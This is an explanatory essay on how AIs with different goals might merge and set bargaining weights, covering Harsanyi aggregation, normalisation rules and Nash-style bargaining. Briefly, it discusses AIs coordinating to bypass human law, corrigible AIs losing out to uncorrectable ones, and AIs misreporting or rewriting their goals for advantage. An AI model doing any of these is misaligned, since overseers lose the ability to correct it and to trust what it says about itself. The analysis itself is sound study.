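# Setting bargaining weights when AI systems with different goals merge

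## What the weights in a merged goal do

In a merger of AI systems, two or more AIs with different goals hand their resources to a single successor, which pursues a combination of those goals. If each AI's goal is to make some number as large as possible, the successor's goal can be the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by a weight. Depending on the weights, the successor might spend everything on one AI's goal and nothing on another's, so the AIs have to agree on the weights before they give up control. Economists have studied similar questions since the 1950s in work on bargaining and social choice. The literature on AI mergers is newer, smaller and mostly informal, and it draws heavily on that work.

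### Dai's proposal

The idea dates from July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) posted *trade or merge?* to the SL4 mailing list. The message first considers two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things that the other does not. Merging saves some of these costs, but somebody has to keep watching the people who run the joint firm, because they have aims of their own. Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge without this continuing oversight. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

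Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one agent whose goal would be a weighted average of all the original goals. AIs that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting the common goal, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. He added that this second process might stop before everyone shares one goal, since once only two blocs remain, nobody is left to act as the third party.

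Dai returned to the subject eleven years later in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), a response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge their utility functions don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also saw a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with an AI that lacks this feature or has it in a different form, so it may lose out to AIs that can merge. A follow-up post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), described another way to reach the scale that merging allows, in which copies of one AI, all loyal to one person, take over ever larger parts of an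 economy. These copies share a single goal, so there are no weights to settle.

Dai's proposal assumes that AIs have utility functions, but nobody writes one into a language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger, so a utility function describes them better. That description is still not a component that engineers could take out of one system and add to another. But a merger need not involve moving such a component. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that AIs might bargain over, among other things, a jointly trained successor's model spec, which is the written description of how the successor should behave. The spec might contain no numbers, but the successor would still have to trade one goal off against the other, and if it does so consistently, its choices imply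 weights.

### Utility functions and why they add

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how to build one from choices. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and we set its utility at 0 for no clips and 1 for 100 clips. It can choose either 60 clips for certain or a gamble that pays 100 clips with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its utility for 60 clips is the value of p at which it is indifferent between the two. If it values each additional clip equally, p is 0.6. If it dislikes risk, p might be 0.8.

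The endpoints were arbitrary, and other endpoints would have given other numbers. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for somebody, then so is au + b for any positive a. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. An AI whose utilities run from 0 to 1 may make exactly the same choices as one whose utilities run from 0 to a million, and the difference in scale doesn't show that either wants its goal more.

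The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the successor follows the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty and sides with the original AIs whenever they all agree, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. With any other goal, it would sometimes choose inconsistently between gambles or pass up an option that all the original AIs preferred.

Real successors might respect unanimity only roughly, but Harsanyi's result still holds approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if the violations of unanimity stay within some bound, the successor's utility function (the merged utility) lies within half that bound of a weighted sum. The weights are the most important numbers in the merged utility, but Harsanyi did not identify them, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*.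 His theorem gives only the function's form.

### Paperclips and thumbtacks

A small example shows what the weights control. AI A wants paperclips and AI B wants thumbtacks. Each assigns one unit of utility to each item it wants, and they agree on all the facts. Region 1 can yield 60 clips or 20 tacks, and region 2 can yield 40 clips or 80 tacks. The AIs can also divide a region between clips and tacks, with each yield proportional to its share of the region.

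Each pair below lists clips first, then tacks. Turning everything into clips gives (100, 0), and turning everything into tacks gives (0, 100). Using each region for what it does best gives (60, 80). The reverse assignment gives (40, 20), which is worse for both AIs. The straight lines from (100, 0) to (60, 80) and from there to (0, 100) make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which neither AI can get more without the other getting less.

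If the AIs split each region in half and acted separately, they would end up with (50, 50). Both do better at (60, 80).

Suppose they merge, and the successor maximizes the number of clips times A's weight plus the number of tacks times B's weight. It can choose what to make in each region separately, because the total is the sum of the two regions' contributions. Region 1 adds 60 times A's weight if it makes clips and 20 times B's weight if it makes tacks, so the successor makes clips there when A's weight is more than one third of B's. Region 2 adds 40 times A's weight for clips or 80 times B's weight for tacks, so the successor makes clips there only when A's weight is more than twice B's.

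| A's weight divided by B's | Region 1 makes | Region 2 makes | Outcome (clips, tacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | tacks | tacks | (0, 100) |
| between 1/3 and 2 | clips | tacks | (60, 80) |
| above 2 | clips | clips | (100, 0) |

With equal weights, (60, 80) scores 140 and each extreme scores 100. If the ratio of the weights is exactly 1/3 or 2, the successor is indifferent among all the points on a straight segment of the frontier, which creates a separate problem for a merger.

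Now suppose B counts its tacks in boxes of ten. B's preferences have not changed, but the middle outcome becomes (60, 8) and B's best outcome becomes (0, 10). Equal weights now give the middle outcome a score of 68 and the all-clips outcome a score of 100, so the successor makes only clips. To undo this, the AIs would have to multiply B's weight by ten. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that a sum that represents a ranking correctly for one choice of scales will usually misrepresent it for another. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the units. Because the unit is arbitrary, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, one can build the weights into the scales and then add, so choosing weights is equivalent to choosing a common scale. The other arbitrary constant, the b in au + b, does not affect the ranking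 because it changes every outcome's score by the same amount.

The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities that the AIs get if they reach no agreement, and each AI's half of the pair is its *fallback*. The successor doesn't use the disagreement point in its calculations, but the point strongly affects whether the AIs merge at all. Nash set both utilities to zero there, which removes the constant b and leaves only the scale of each function open. In the simplest version of the example, A and B both get nothing if talks fail, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Every outcome on the frontier is then acceptable to both, though only barely at the two ends. If A could instead get 70 clips without B's consent, it would turn down any merger with a weight ratio between 1/3 and 2, because all such mergers give it 60.

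### A weight is not a share

An AI's *share*, meaning what its goal gets in the outcome, depends on both the weights and the frontier, so a weight of 30% need not bring 30% of the proceeds. With a frontier shaped like the one in the example, the share moves in jumps. A has 25% of the total weight at a ratio of 1/3 and about 67% at a ratio of 2, and anywhere between these figures it gets the same 60 clips. A would therefore gain nothing by bargaining its weight up from 30% to 65%. At 70%, it would get all 100 clips, and B would drop from 80 tacks to none.

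Dai himself ran into this within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (September 2008). In his example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe turns into its favourite item and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each, so they have a reason to cooperate. Suppose they build a successor that gives the two goals equal weight, and the clip project has a 51% chance of success and the staple project 49%. The successor goes for clips, and the staple AI gets nothing for its half of the assets. Knowing this beforehand, the staple AI refuses to merge. Adjusting the weights does not help, because if staples get slightly more weight, the successor abandons clips altogether. Both AIs would agree to merge if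 each project had a close to even chance of being chosen, but a successor that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two projects.

Dai took this as a reason to doubt that merged AIs would be rational in the textbook sense. The case is extreme because neither AI gets any value from partial success. A and B, in contrast, get some value from any number of clips or tacks, and a wide range of weights leads to their compromise at (60, 80).

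A second example in the same message concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Both value the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting alone, each would pay for a try because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 units from a try and leaves the safe shut. Here too, both AIs would rather not merge, although they want the same thing. When AIs disagree about facts, a merger therefore has to settle more than the weights on their goals.

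### Reading the weights back from an outcome

The weights can also be calculated from the outcome. Suppose A and B have agreed on (60, 80) and want a successor that will carry it out. From that point, each extra clip means giving up 2 tacks, since the frontier falls from 80 tacks to none as clips rise from 60 to 100. Each clip given up adds only a third of a tack. A successor that stays at (60, 80) must therefore value a clip at no less than a third of a tack and no more than 2 tacks. These limits, the same as before, are the slopes of the frontier on either side of the point.

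For any point on any frontier, some ratio of weights makes that point optimal for the merged goal, provided the AIs can use lotteries or divide things up, so that the set of possible outcomes is convex. Each frontier point has a straight line through it that touches the set without cutting into it, and the steepness of the line is a ratio of weights. Where the frontier curves smoothly, there is only one such line and so only one ratio. At a corner such as (60, 80), there are many such lines, so a range of ratios works. Halfway along an edge, at (80, 40), the ratio has to be exactly 2, but that ratio makes every other point on the edge optimal too, so the weights alone don't ensure that the successor chooses (80, 40).

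At a corner, the choice among the permitted ratios matters only because the AIs don't know everything in advance. Equal weights and weights that count a clip as half a tack are both compatible with the outcome A and B agreed on. But suppose region 2 unexpectedly turns out to yield 100 clips instead of 40. A successor with equal weights switches the region to clips, which leaves B with nothing. A successor that counts a clip as half a tack keeps the region on tacks, because it values 100 clips the same as 50 tacks and the region yields 80.

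Economists who model climate change routinely start with an outcome and work out the weights that produce it. Several of their models divide the world into regions and maximise the sum of the regions' welfare. A dollar adds more welfare in a poor region than in a rich one, so an unweighted model recommends moving income from rich to poor until incomes are equal. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how modellers prevent this. They first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and record how much welfare an extra dollar adds in each. They then use the inverse of that figure as the region's weight and run the model again. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, as is commonly assumed, a region ten times as rich per head gets ten times the weight. An extra dollar now counts the same everywhere, so the model no longer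 recommends redistributing income. Stanton fairly objects that this presents a strong ethical assumption as a technical step. The weights look like a judgement about whose welfare matters, but the modellers derived them from the existing distribution of income.

*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) extends this idea by showing that different property rights justify different weights in such models. One set of weights follows if countries have a right to pollute, and another if they have a right to be free of pollution. Each set leads to a different efficient outcome, and the outcomes differ only in who bears the cost of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Merging AIs are a close parallel, because what each party may do, or can do, without a deal shapes the outcome, and the weights then reflect it.

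Any efficient deal between A and B will therefore look as if someone had chosen weights and maximised the weighted sum of their utilities, however the deal was actually reached. Theories of what fixes the weights differ partly in where they start. One starts with the utility functions, rescales them by some impartial rule, called a *normalisation*, then adds them and accepts whatever outcome maximises the sum. Most of the others start with the outcome and work back to the weights. The outcome might come from a neutral bargaining rule, such as Nash's, or from the odds of winning a conflict, so that an AI with a 60% chance of victory merges on 60–40 terms. Some theorists let each side's threats shape the disagreement point, while others hold that threats made only to extract concessions should be ignored. There may also be no principle that singles out one split, in which case A and B would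 need a convention, or an outcome that stands out enough for each to expect the other to expect it.

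## The view that goals should be put on a common scale and added

"Equal weights" means nothing until the units are fixed, so A and B could start by choosing a rule that puts both utility functions on one scale. They would then add the rescaled functions and build a successor that maximises the total. If the rule is the same for every AI and its result doesn't depend on the units in which an AI writes down its utilities, then equal weights on the rescaled functions treat the AIs equally. A and B would also have nothing left to bargain over, because two AIs that know each other's preferences and options could separately calculate the same weights.

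Goals are hard to put on a common scale because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. The functions alone don't determine how one agent's utilities compare with another's. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that simply adding the utilities the parties declare would let any party raise its own weight by scaling up its utilities.

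A common scale could be useful even if there is no fact about how utilities compare. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that someone who proposes one might be claiming that people's best and worst utilities really are the same, might think that they differ but want to stop a person with enormously strong preferences from dominating everyone else, or might only want a device for reaching an equitable agreement where there is no fact to discover. Merging AIs need only such a device. A and B don't have to know whether A really wants clips more than B wants tacks, but they do need a reason to choose one device over another, because different devices can give different weights.

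### Range and variance

The simplest candidate is *range normalisation*, also known as the zero-one or min-max rule. It sets each AI's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

rescaled utility of x = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

Only the division affects the successor's choices, since it gives each AI a weight of 1 divided by its range. In the example, clips and tacks both run from 0 to 100, so both AIs get a weight of 1/100 and the successor chooses (60, 80). If B counts its tacks in boxes of ten, its range shrinks to 10 and its weight rises to 1/10, which cancels the change of units.

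*Variance normalisation* instead makes utilities equally spread out over a stated set of options. If option x has probability p(x) and the AI's average utility over the set is m, then:

variance = the sum, over all x, of p(x) × (u(x) − m)²

rescaled utility of x = (u(x) − m) / √variance

There are four ways to devote each whole region to one product. If we count them as equally likely, the clip totals are 100, 60, 40 and 0, with a variance of 1,300, and the matching tack totals are 0, 80, 20 and 100, with a variance of 1,700. A's weight is therefore √(1,700/1,300), or about 1.14, times B's, and the successor again chooses (60, 80).

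MacAskill and colleagues argue for variance normalisation because it gives every party "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is true, but the mathematics is the same and they intend the argument for both cases. They object that range normalisation gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family with a lie. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie has to tell the truth. An AI with an all-or-nothing goal would have the same advantage in a merger. Any choice that decides its success moves its utility from 0 to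 1, while A gains only a hundredth of its range from each clip. If the options split fairly evenly between success and failure, such an AI has a large variance for its range, and variance normalisation scales its utilities down.

MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first starts from an AI with a flat utility function, which assigns every option the same utility. It would add the same constant to every total, so it would never affect the successor's choice. They therefore measure a party's say by how far its rescaled utility function lies from the nearest flat one. With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest flat list is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving parties equal say means giving their utility functions equal variance.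 But measuring distance by the largest gap on any single option makes the same argument support range normalisation. They prefer the straight-line measure because it treats all directions in the space alike, but concede that it isn't obviously the right one.

Their other argument for variance normalisation uses the idea of voting power. They ask how much a party would expect to gain from slightly more weight if it knew nothing about the goals its own will be combined with. The chance that the extra weight changes the choice between two options is proportional to the difference in utility the party sees between them, and so is the party's gain if that happens. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, which, averaged over pairs of options, is a multiple of the variance. Only variance normalisation makes this expected gain the same for every party. The proof needs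 strong assumptions of ignorance, for instance that no option is more likely than another to win before anyone knows the other goals. These assumptions don't hold for A and B, who are about to merge and have studied each other's plans.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, was less sure that any method is best. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong reports that the group found no normalisation clearly better than the others in every way, and that range, the crudest, has the best formal properties. For example, adding a duplicate of an existing option changes the variance but not the range.

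### Which outcomes count

Suppose B could also inflict a loss of 300 on A without gaining anything, say by destroying 300 clips that A has stored elsewhere. A's utilities now run from −300 to 100, a range of 400, while B's range is still 100. The ratio of A's weight to B's falls from 1 to 1/4. This is below 1/3, so the successor makes tacks in both regions and the outcome changes from (60, 80) to (0, 100).

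A loses its 60 clips only because somebody added a terrible outcome to the list. Under range normalisation, the more an AI stands to lose, the less each unit of its utility counts. B has not threatened anything, and neither the AIs' preferences nor the regions' yields have changed. Armstrong had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that it isn't clear why the worst outcome should matter, and that counting it seems to invite extortion. A reader of his post also objected that the rule lets extremely far-fetched possibilities determine behaviour.

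Variance normalisation helps only if the terrible outcome is improbable. If it joins the other four as one of five equally likely outcomes, the weight ratio is about 0.29, and the successor again makes only tacks. If its probability is 1% and the other four share the rest equally, the ratio is about 0.83, and the successor still chooses (60, 80). Above 14%, it makes only tacks. So A and B would have to agree on a probability for something that neither proposes to do. If they instead count every option once, the answer depends on how they list the options, because "melt the clips" and "sink the clips" might be one option or two.

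Armstrong himself preferred to measure from the average outcome to the best one, ignoring the worst except as it affects the average. With five equally likely outcomes, that gives a ratio of 1/2 and keeps (60, 80). MacAskill and colleagues reject this method because it treats mirror-image utility functions differently. It gives a function with a few extremely bad outcomes much more influence than the same function turned upside down, which has a few extremely good ones.

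A and B could try to avoid these problems by counting only the options available each time the successor makes a choice, but the successor's preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose three AIs with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have merged and the options are X, Y and Z. The first AI ranks them Z, Y, X from best to worst, the second X, Z, Y, and the third Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, every normalisation of this kind gives the same result, because each AI prefers one option to the other. The successor therefore picks Y over X with 0.7 of the weight in favour, Z over Y with 0.7, and X over Z with 0.6.

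MacAskill and colleagues, who give this proof, conclude that one should fix the scale once, over all the choices that might ever come up, using the probabilities one assigned to them before learning anything. This prevents the circles, but it brings back the question of how likely B is to destroy the clips, now judged from a state of ignorance that neither AI is still in. A and B may also have started from different probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues reply that adding up the preferences of people with different beliefs requires shared probabilities anyway, which is true, but A and B still have to agree on them.

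A scale therefore depends on which outcomes the parties count and how heavily they count them, and the utility functions don't settle either question.

### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong (2013) raised a different objection in *Gains from trade*, five years before his post on comparing theories. He argued that normalising utilities in the abstract ignores power. In his example, the New Republic, which spans the galaxy and has battle fleets and the industry of countless star systems, meets a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If they put their utilities on a common scale without regard to what each controls, and add them, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production will go towards satisfying the slug. The Republic would not accept this. Armstrong adds that the Republic is itself a merger of countless individuals, so it makes little sense to give it the same weight as one slug.

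His alternative, the *mutual-worth rule*, scores each party's outcomes on a scale where zero is what it gets with no deal and one is what it would get if it also made all the other party's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of their scores. The Republic would gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so counting that gain as one unit multiplies everything the Republic cares about by an enormous number. The slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the Republic, and this also counts as only one unit, so the Republic dominates the sum almost completely.

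Suppose A controls 70% of each region and B controls 30%. Without a deal they get (70, 30). Full control would give A 100 clips, a gain of 30, or B 100 tacks, a gain of 70. The rule therefore sets A's weight at 70/30, or about 2.3, times B's. That is above 2, so the successor makes only clips. The outcome is (100, 0), and B loses the 30 tacks it could have made on its own.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai showed that small differences can change the result sharply. Suppose Alice owns 11 units of a resource, Carol owns 10, and each values every unit equally. Alice could gain 10 units from Carol and Carol could gain 11 from Alice, so Alice gets a slightly larger weight and therefore receives all 21 units. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would then have reason to refuse a gift of one unit if Carol were given three at the same time, because Carol would become the richer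 party and receive everything. Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum will select one end of a straight frontier, and that real valuations are rarely so linear.

A third commenter questioned whether the rule measures power. A slug that is devoted to its one leaf, and would only very slightly prefer a galaxy full of leaves, gets a huge weight because controlling the Republic is worth almost nothing to it. If the slug is even more self-centred than the Republic, its wishes prevail, though the Republic can't lose more than the most it could have gained. AIs that expected to bargain under this rule would benefit from rewriting their goals to stop caring about whatever they don't control. They could also lie about their goals. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) proves that a party that knows everyone's preferences can misreport its own and force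 any single outcome the rule allows, though the same is true of the best-known bargaining rules.

### Deals that leave a party worse off

Armstrong knew that his rule could leave someone worse off than no deal would. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as a reason to reject the rule, along with the whole method of normalising first and accepting whatever maximises the sum. He studies cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but have reason to think they decide alike. He accepts that they should all maximise the same weighted sum, and proves that when each agent's own frontier is smooth, they waste possible gains if they use different weights. But he objects to choosing the weights without looking at what each party would get.

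He gives a small example with two players, each of whom has two possible actions. Their utilities in the four possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts for itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 makes a sacrifice | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 acts against its own interest | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both do | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so variance normalisation weights them equally. The sum of their utilities is highest when player 1 gives up one unit so that player 2 can have three. Player 1 gets nothing in return, so it would rather have no deal.

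This example is weaker than it looks, because no available outcome would have made player 1 better off than acting alone, so the two arguably had no reason to merge. But the problem also arises when both could gain from merging. Suppose A and B can get (70, 30) on their own and (75, 50) is also available. Range normalisation over all the outcomes still selects (60, 80), so A, which brought most of the resources, would lose 10 clips by merging. The mutual-worth rule avoids that loss but takes everything from B.

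Armstrong defended this view by arguing that the parties should accept occasional losses for the sake of larger gains elsewhere. Somebody who doesn't know whom they will meet is as likely to be on the winning side of a lopsided deal as on the losing side. Suppose, in rescaled units, that one possible deal gives both parties 0.5 and another gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.3. A party with an even chance of either role expects 0.5 from the first deal and 0.6 from the second. Commenters replied that one can't average across encounters like this, because a rescaled unit is worth different amounts in different encounters. They also said that most agents have some idea of how powerful they are. In Dai's example, Alice is equally likely to meet somebody slightly richer or somebody with almost nothing. Under the mutual-worth rule, she is equally likely to lose everything or to gain very little.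 Armstrong said that he had been assuming "maximum ignorance".

Pivato provides the best reply to Treutlein, because his rule still adds utilities but allows only deals that leave no party below the status quo. It sets each party's status quo at 0 and the best that party could get from any such deal at 1, then picks the deal with the highest total. Economists call this the relative utilitarian solution. Pivato imagines a society that must choose one rule for a long random series of future bargains, in which each person has an equal chance of every role. He proves that, for a certain class of such series, this rule gives each person the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the units in which utility is measured. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* derives the same solution from Nash's four conditions for a bargain, with one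 replaced.

If A and B would get (50, 50) without a deal, Pivato's rule gives A about 1.33 times B's weight and selects (60, 80). If they would get (70, 30) instead, the acceptable deals lie on the straight stretch of the frontier from (70, 60) to (85, 30). A's greatest possible gain is 15 clips and B's is 30 tacks, so A's weight is exactly twice B's. Every deal on the stretch then scores the same, and the rule can't choose among them. Pivato excludes such ties by assuming that frontiers always curve. Where they don't, the rule leaves A and B to haggle over the entire gain from merging, although it was meant to make haggling unnecessary.

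The argument from ignorance also fits some parties better than others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compared bargaining with adding for a person torn between moral theories, and tentatively concluded that at least one version of adding is better. But an AI can refuse to merge, whereas a person's moral theories can't leave the negotiation, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean for them. An AI also knows which side it is on, and it may give up its resources only once, so it can't count on later bargains to make up for a bad one. Treutlein adds that if the parties really are uncertain about what they will face, they can include that uncertainty in the bargaining problem and divide the expected gains directly. Pivato's result would be most persuasive to AIs that committed themselves to his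 rule early, before any of them knew how strong it would be.

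## The view that a neutral bargaining rule should pick the outcome

Under normalisation, A and B set the weights first and accept whatever outcome results, which is how A could lose 10 clips by merging. They could instead use a neutral rule to pick a point on the frontier, based only on what they can achieve together and what each would get without a deal. They would then derive the weights from that point.

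Economists usually argue for a neutral bargaining rule by stating general conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. According to Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational negotiators would agree on, while others treat the same mathematics as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give. An axiom can be convincing as a description of hard bargaining but not as advice, or the reverse.

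### Nash's rule

Nash assumed that both parties are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. His rule has to meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another available outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a utility function does not change which outcome the rule picks.
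- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the chosen outcome is still available and the disagreement point has not moved, the rule picks the same outcome as before.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below its fallback, it picks the one with the largest value of

(A's utility − A's fallback) × (B's utility − B's fallback)

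With fallbacks of 0, the Nash product is the number of clips times the number of tacks. The outcome (60, 80) has a product of 4,800, compared with 2,500 for splitting each region in half. The product falls in either direction along the frontier from (60, 80), so (60, 80) is the Nash solution. Counting tacks in boxes of ten divides every product by ten, so (60, 80) still has the highest product.

The proof that no other rule meets the conditions is short. If we count clips in lots of 60 and tacks in lots of 80, (60, 80) becomes (1, 1). No available outcome then has a total above 2. If one did, A and B could run a lottery between it and (1, 1), with most of the probability on (1, 1), and get a product above 1, but (1, 1) already has the highest available product. Now suppose A and B could choose any point on or below the straight line from 120 clips to 160 tacks. In lots, that line runs from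 (2, 0) to (0, 2), so this larger set of options is symmetric. Efficiency and symmetry then require the midpoint, (1, 1), which is (60, 80). That outcome is still available when we remove the options A and B don't really have, so independence requires the rule to keep it.

The Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum in which each AI's weight is 1 divided by its own gain at that solution. This is because a small change in the outcome changes the product of the gains by (change for A × B's gain) + (change for B × A's gain), and at the Nash solution no available change makes this sum positive. At (60, 80), the weights are 1/60 and 1/80, so A's weight is 80/60, or about 1.33, times B's. This ratio is inside the permitted range of 1/3 to 2, and a successor with these weights will choose (60, 80).

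On this scale, each AI gains 1 from the Nash solution. Someone who wanted to maximise the total gain would choose that solution, and so would someone who wanted to help whichever AI gains least. No other outcome has a scale on which both would choose it. The argument is attractive, but it can't show that the scale is right, because A and B have to know the Nash solution before they can work out the scale.

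Nash's rule also settles the case that Pivato's rule could not. If A and B would get (70, 30) without a deal, it picks (77.5, 45), the midpoint of the line segment of acceptable deals. The agreement would have to state this division, because the weights alone don't determine it in this case. Nash's axioms take the fallbacks as given, whether they come from a peaceful split, a fight or a threat.

### Haggling that leads to the same place

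Some of the support for Nash's rule doesn't depend on the axioms. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% chance that the talks collapse and both AIs get nothing. A will then offer B just enough to make B accept, which is 90% of the tacks B would get by refusing and having its own offer accepted. B likewise offers A 90% of the clips in A's offer. The two offers therefore have the same product of clips and tacks, so they lie on either side of the Nash solution. A would offer (63.6, 72.8), and B would offer (57.2, 80.9).

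With a 1% chance of collapse, A would offer (60.4, 79.3). As the chance shrinks towards zero, both offers approach (60, 80). Kıbrıs credits the general result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, who proved it in 1986 for the case where the parties become more and more patient. AIs that haggled this way would end up near the Nash solution even if neither had accepted Nash's axioms.

The result depends on the parties being equally patient. To allow for unequal bargaining power, economists drop the symmetry condition and give each gain an exponent before multiplying. The exponents add up to 1, and each AI's weight becomes its exponent divided by its gain. In the example, A could have anything from 20% to 60% of the bargaining power and the outcome would still be (60, 80), because that point is a corner of the frontier.

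### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose the frontier for A and B at first runs from (100, 0) through about (66.7, 66.7) to (0, 100). This frontier is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule gives each AI 66.7. Then they discover a way to reach (60, 80) as well, and keep all their earlier options. For any given number of tacks, A can now have at least as many clips as before. Nash's rule nevertheless moves them to (60, 80), so the discovery leaves A with 6.7 fewer clips.

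According to *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, Kalai and Smorodinsky had noticed that a party can lose in this way. Their 1975 paper, *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with *monotonicity*, which requires that if the set of options grows while the most that B could get stays the same, A must not end up worse off, and vice versa. Again, only one rule meets all four conditions.

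To apply it, A and B first find the most that each could get without pushing the other below its fallback. These two maximums form the *ideal point*, which they usually can't reach. They draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and pick the outcome where the line crosses the frontier, which gives each AI the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. With the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (100, 100), the line crosses the frontier at (66.7, 66.7), so each AI gets two thirds of its maximum. The successor would use region 1 and one sixth of region 2 for clips, and the rest of region 2 for tacks.

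The proof works in the opposite direction to Nash's, from a smaller menu to a larger one. The smaller menu is symmetric, so its answer is (66.7, 66.7). The larger menu, which is the real one, adds options but leaves each AI's maximum the same, so by monotonicity neither AI can get less. Since (66.7, 66.7) is still on the frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the answer is still (66.7, 66.7).

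This outcome is harder to build into a successor than Nash's. It lies on a straight edge of the frontier, so A and B would need to specify both the weights and how to divide region 2.

The *egalitarian rule*, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both parties the same gain, as large as possible. It meets a stronger form of monotonicity, under which nobody loses when the menu grows, even if the maximums change. To achieve this, Kalai gave up scale invariance. If A and B count single items, the rule also picks (66.7, 66.7). If B counts boxes of ten, equal gains mean one clip for every box, so A gets about 9.7 clips and B gets 96.8 tacks. The two AIs would therefore need an agreed exchange rate between their utilities, which is what they lacked in the first place.

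### Do options that nobody takes matter?

Both scale-invariant rules pick (60, 80) on the larger menu in Nash's proof, where A could get up to 120 clips and B up to 160 tacks. On the real menu, both maximums are 100. B's maximum has fallen by more than A's, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shifts the outcome towards A. Nash's rule still picks (60, 80), because neither AI was going to take the options that were removed.

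There is a good case that such options matter, because the AIs can bargain with outcomes that neither expects to get. For example, A can offer to stop asking for 100 clips if B stops asking for 100 tacks. Suppose a physical limit prevents the regions from yielding more than 60 clips in total, so A can no longer make this offer. Nash's rule still picks (60, 80), which now gives A its maximum and B 80% of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would instead pick (50, 83.3), which gives each AI five sixths of its maximum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite a related objection from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who suggested in 1957 that a change in the most a party could get may change its "levels of aspiration" and so the bargain.

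Nash defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives by imagining two parties who agree on a fair bargain from a large set of possible outcomes. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue certain other outcomes, which leaves them with a smaller set and the same bargain. The defence is incomplete because, by the time the parties make the promise, they have already used their extreme options to reach the bargain. If those options had been missing from the start, the parties might have reached a different bargain.

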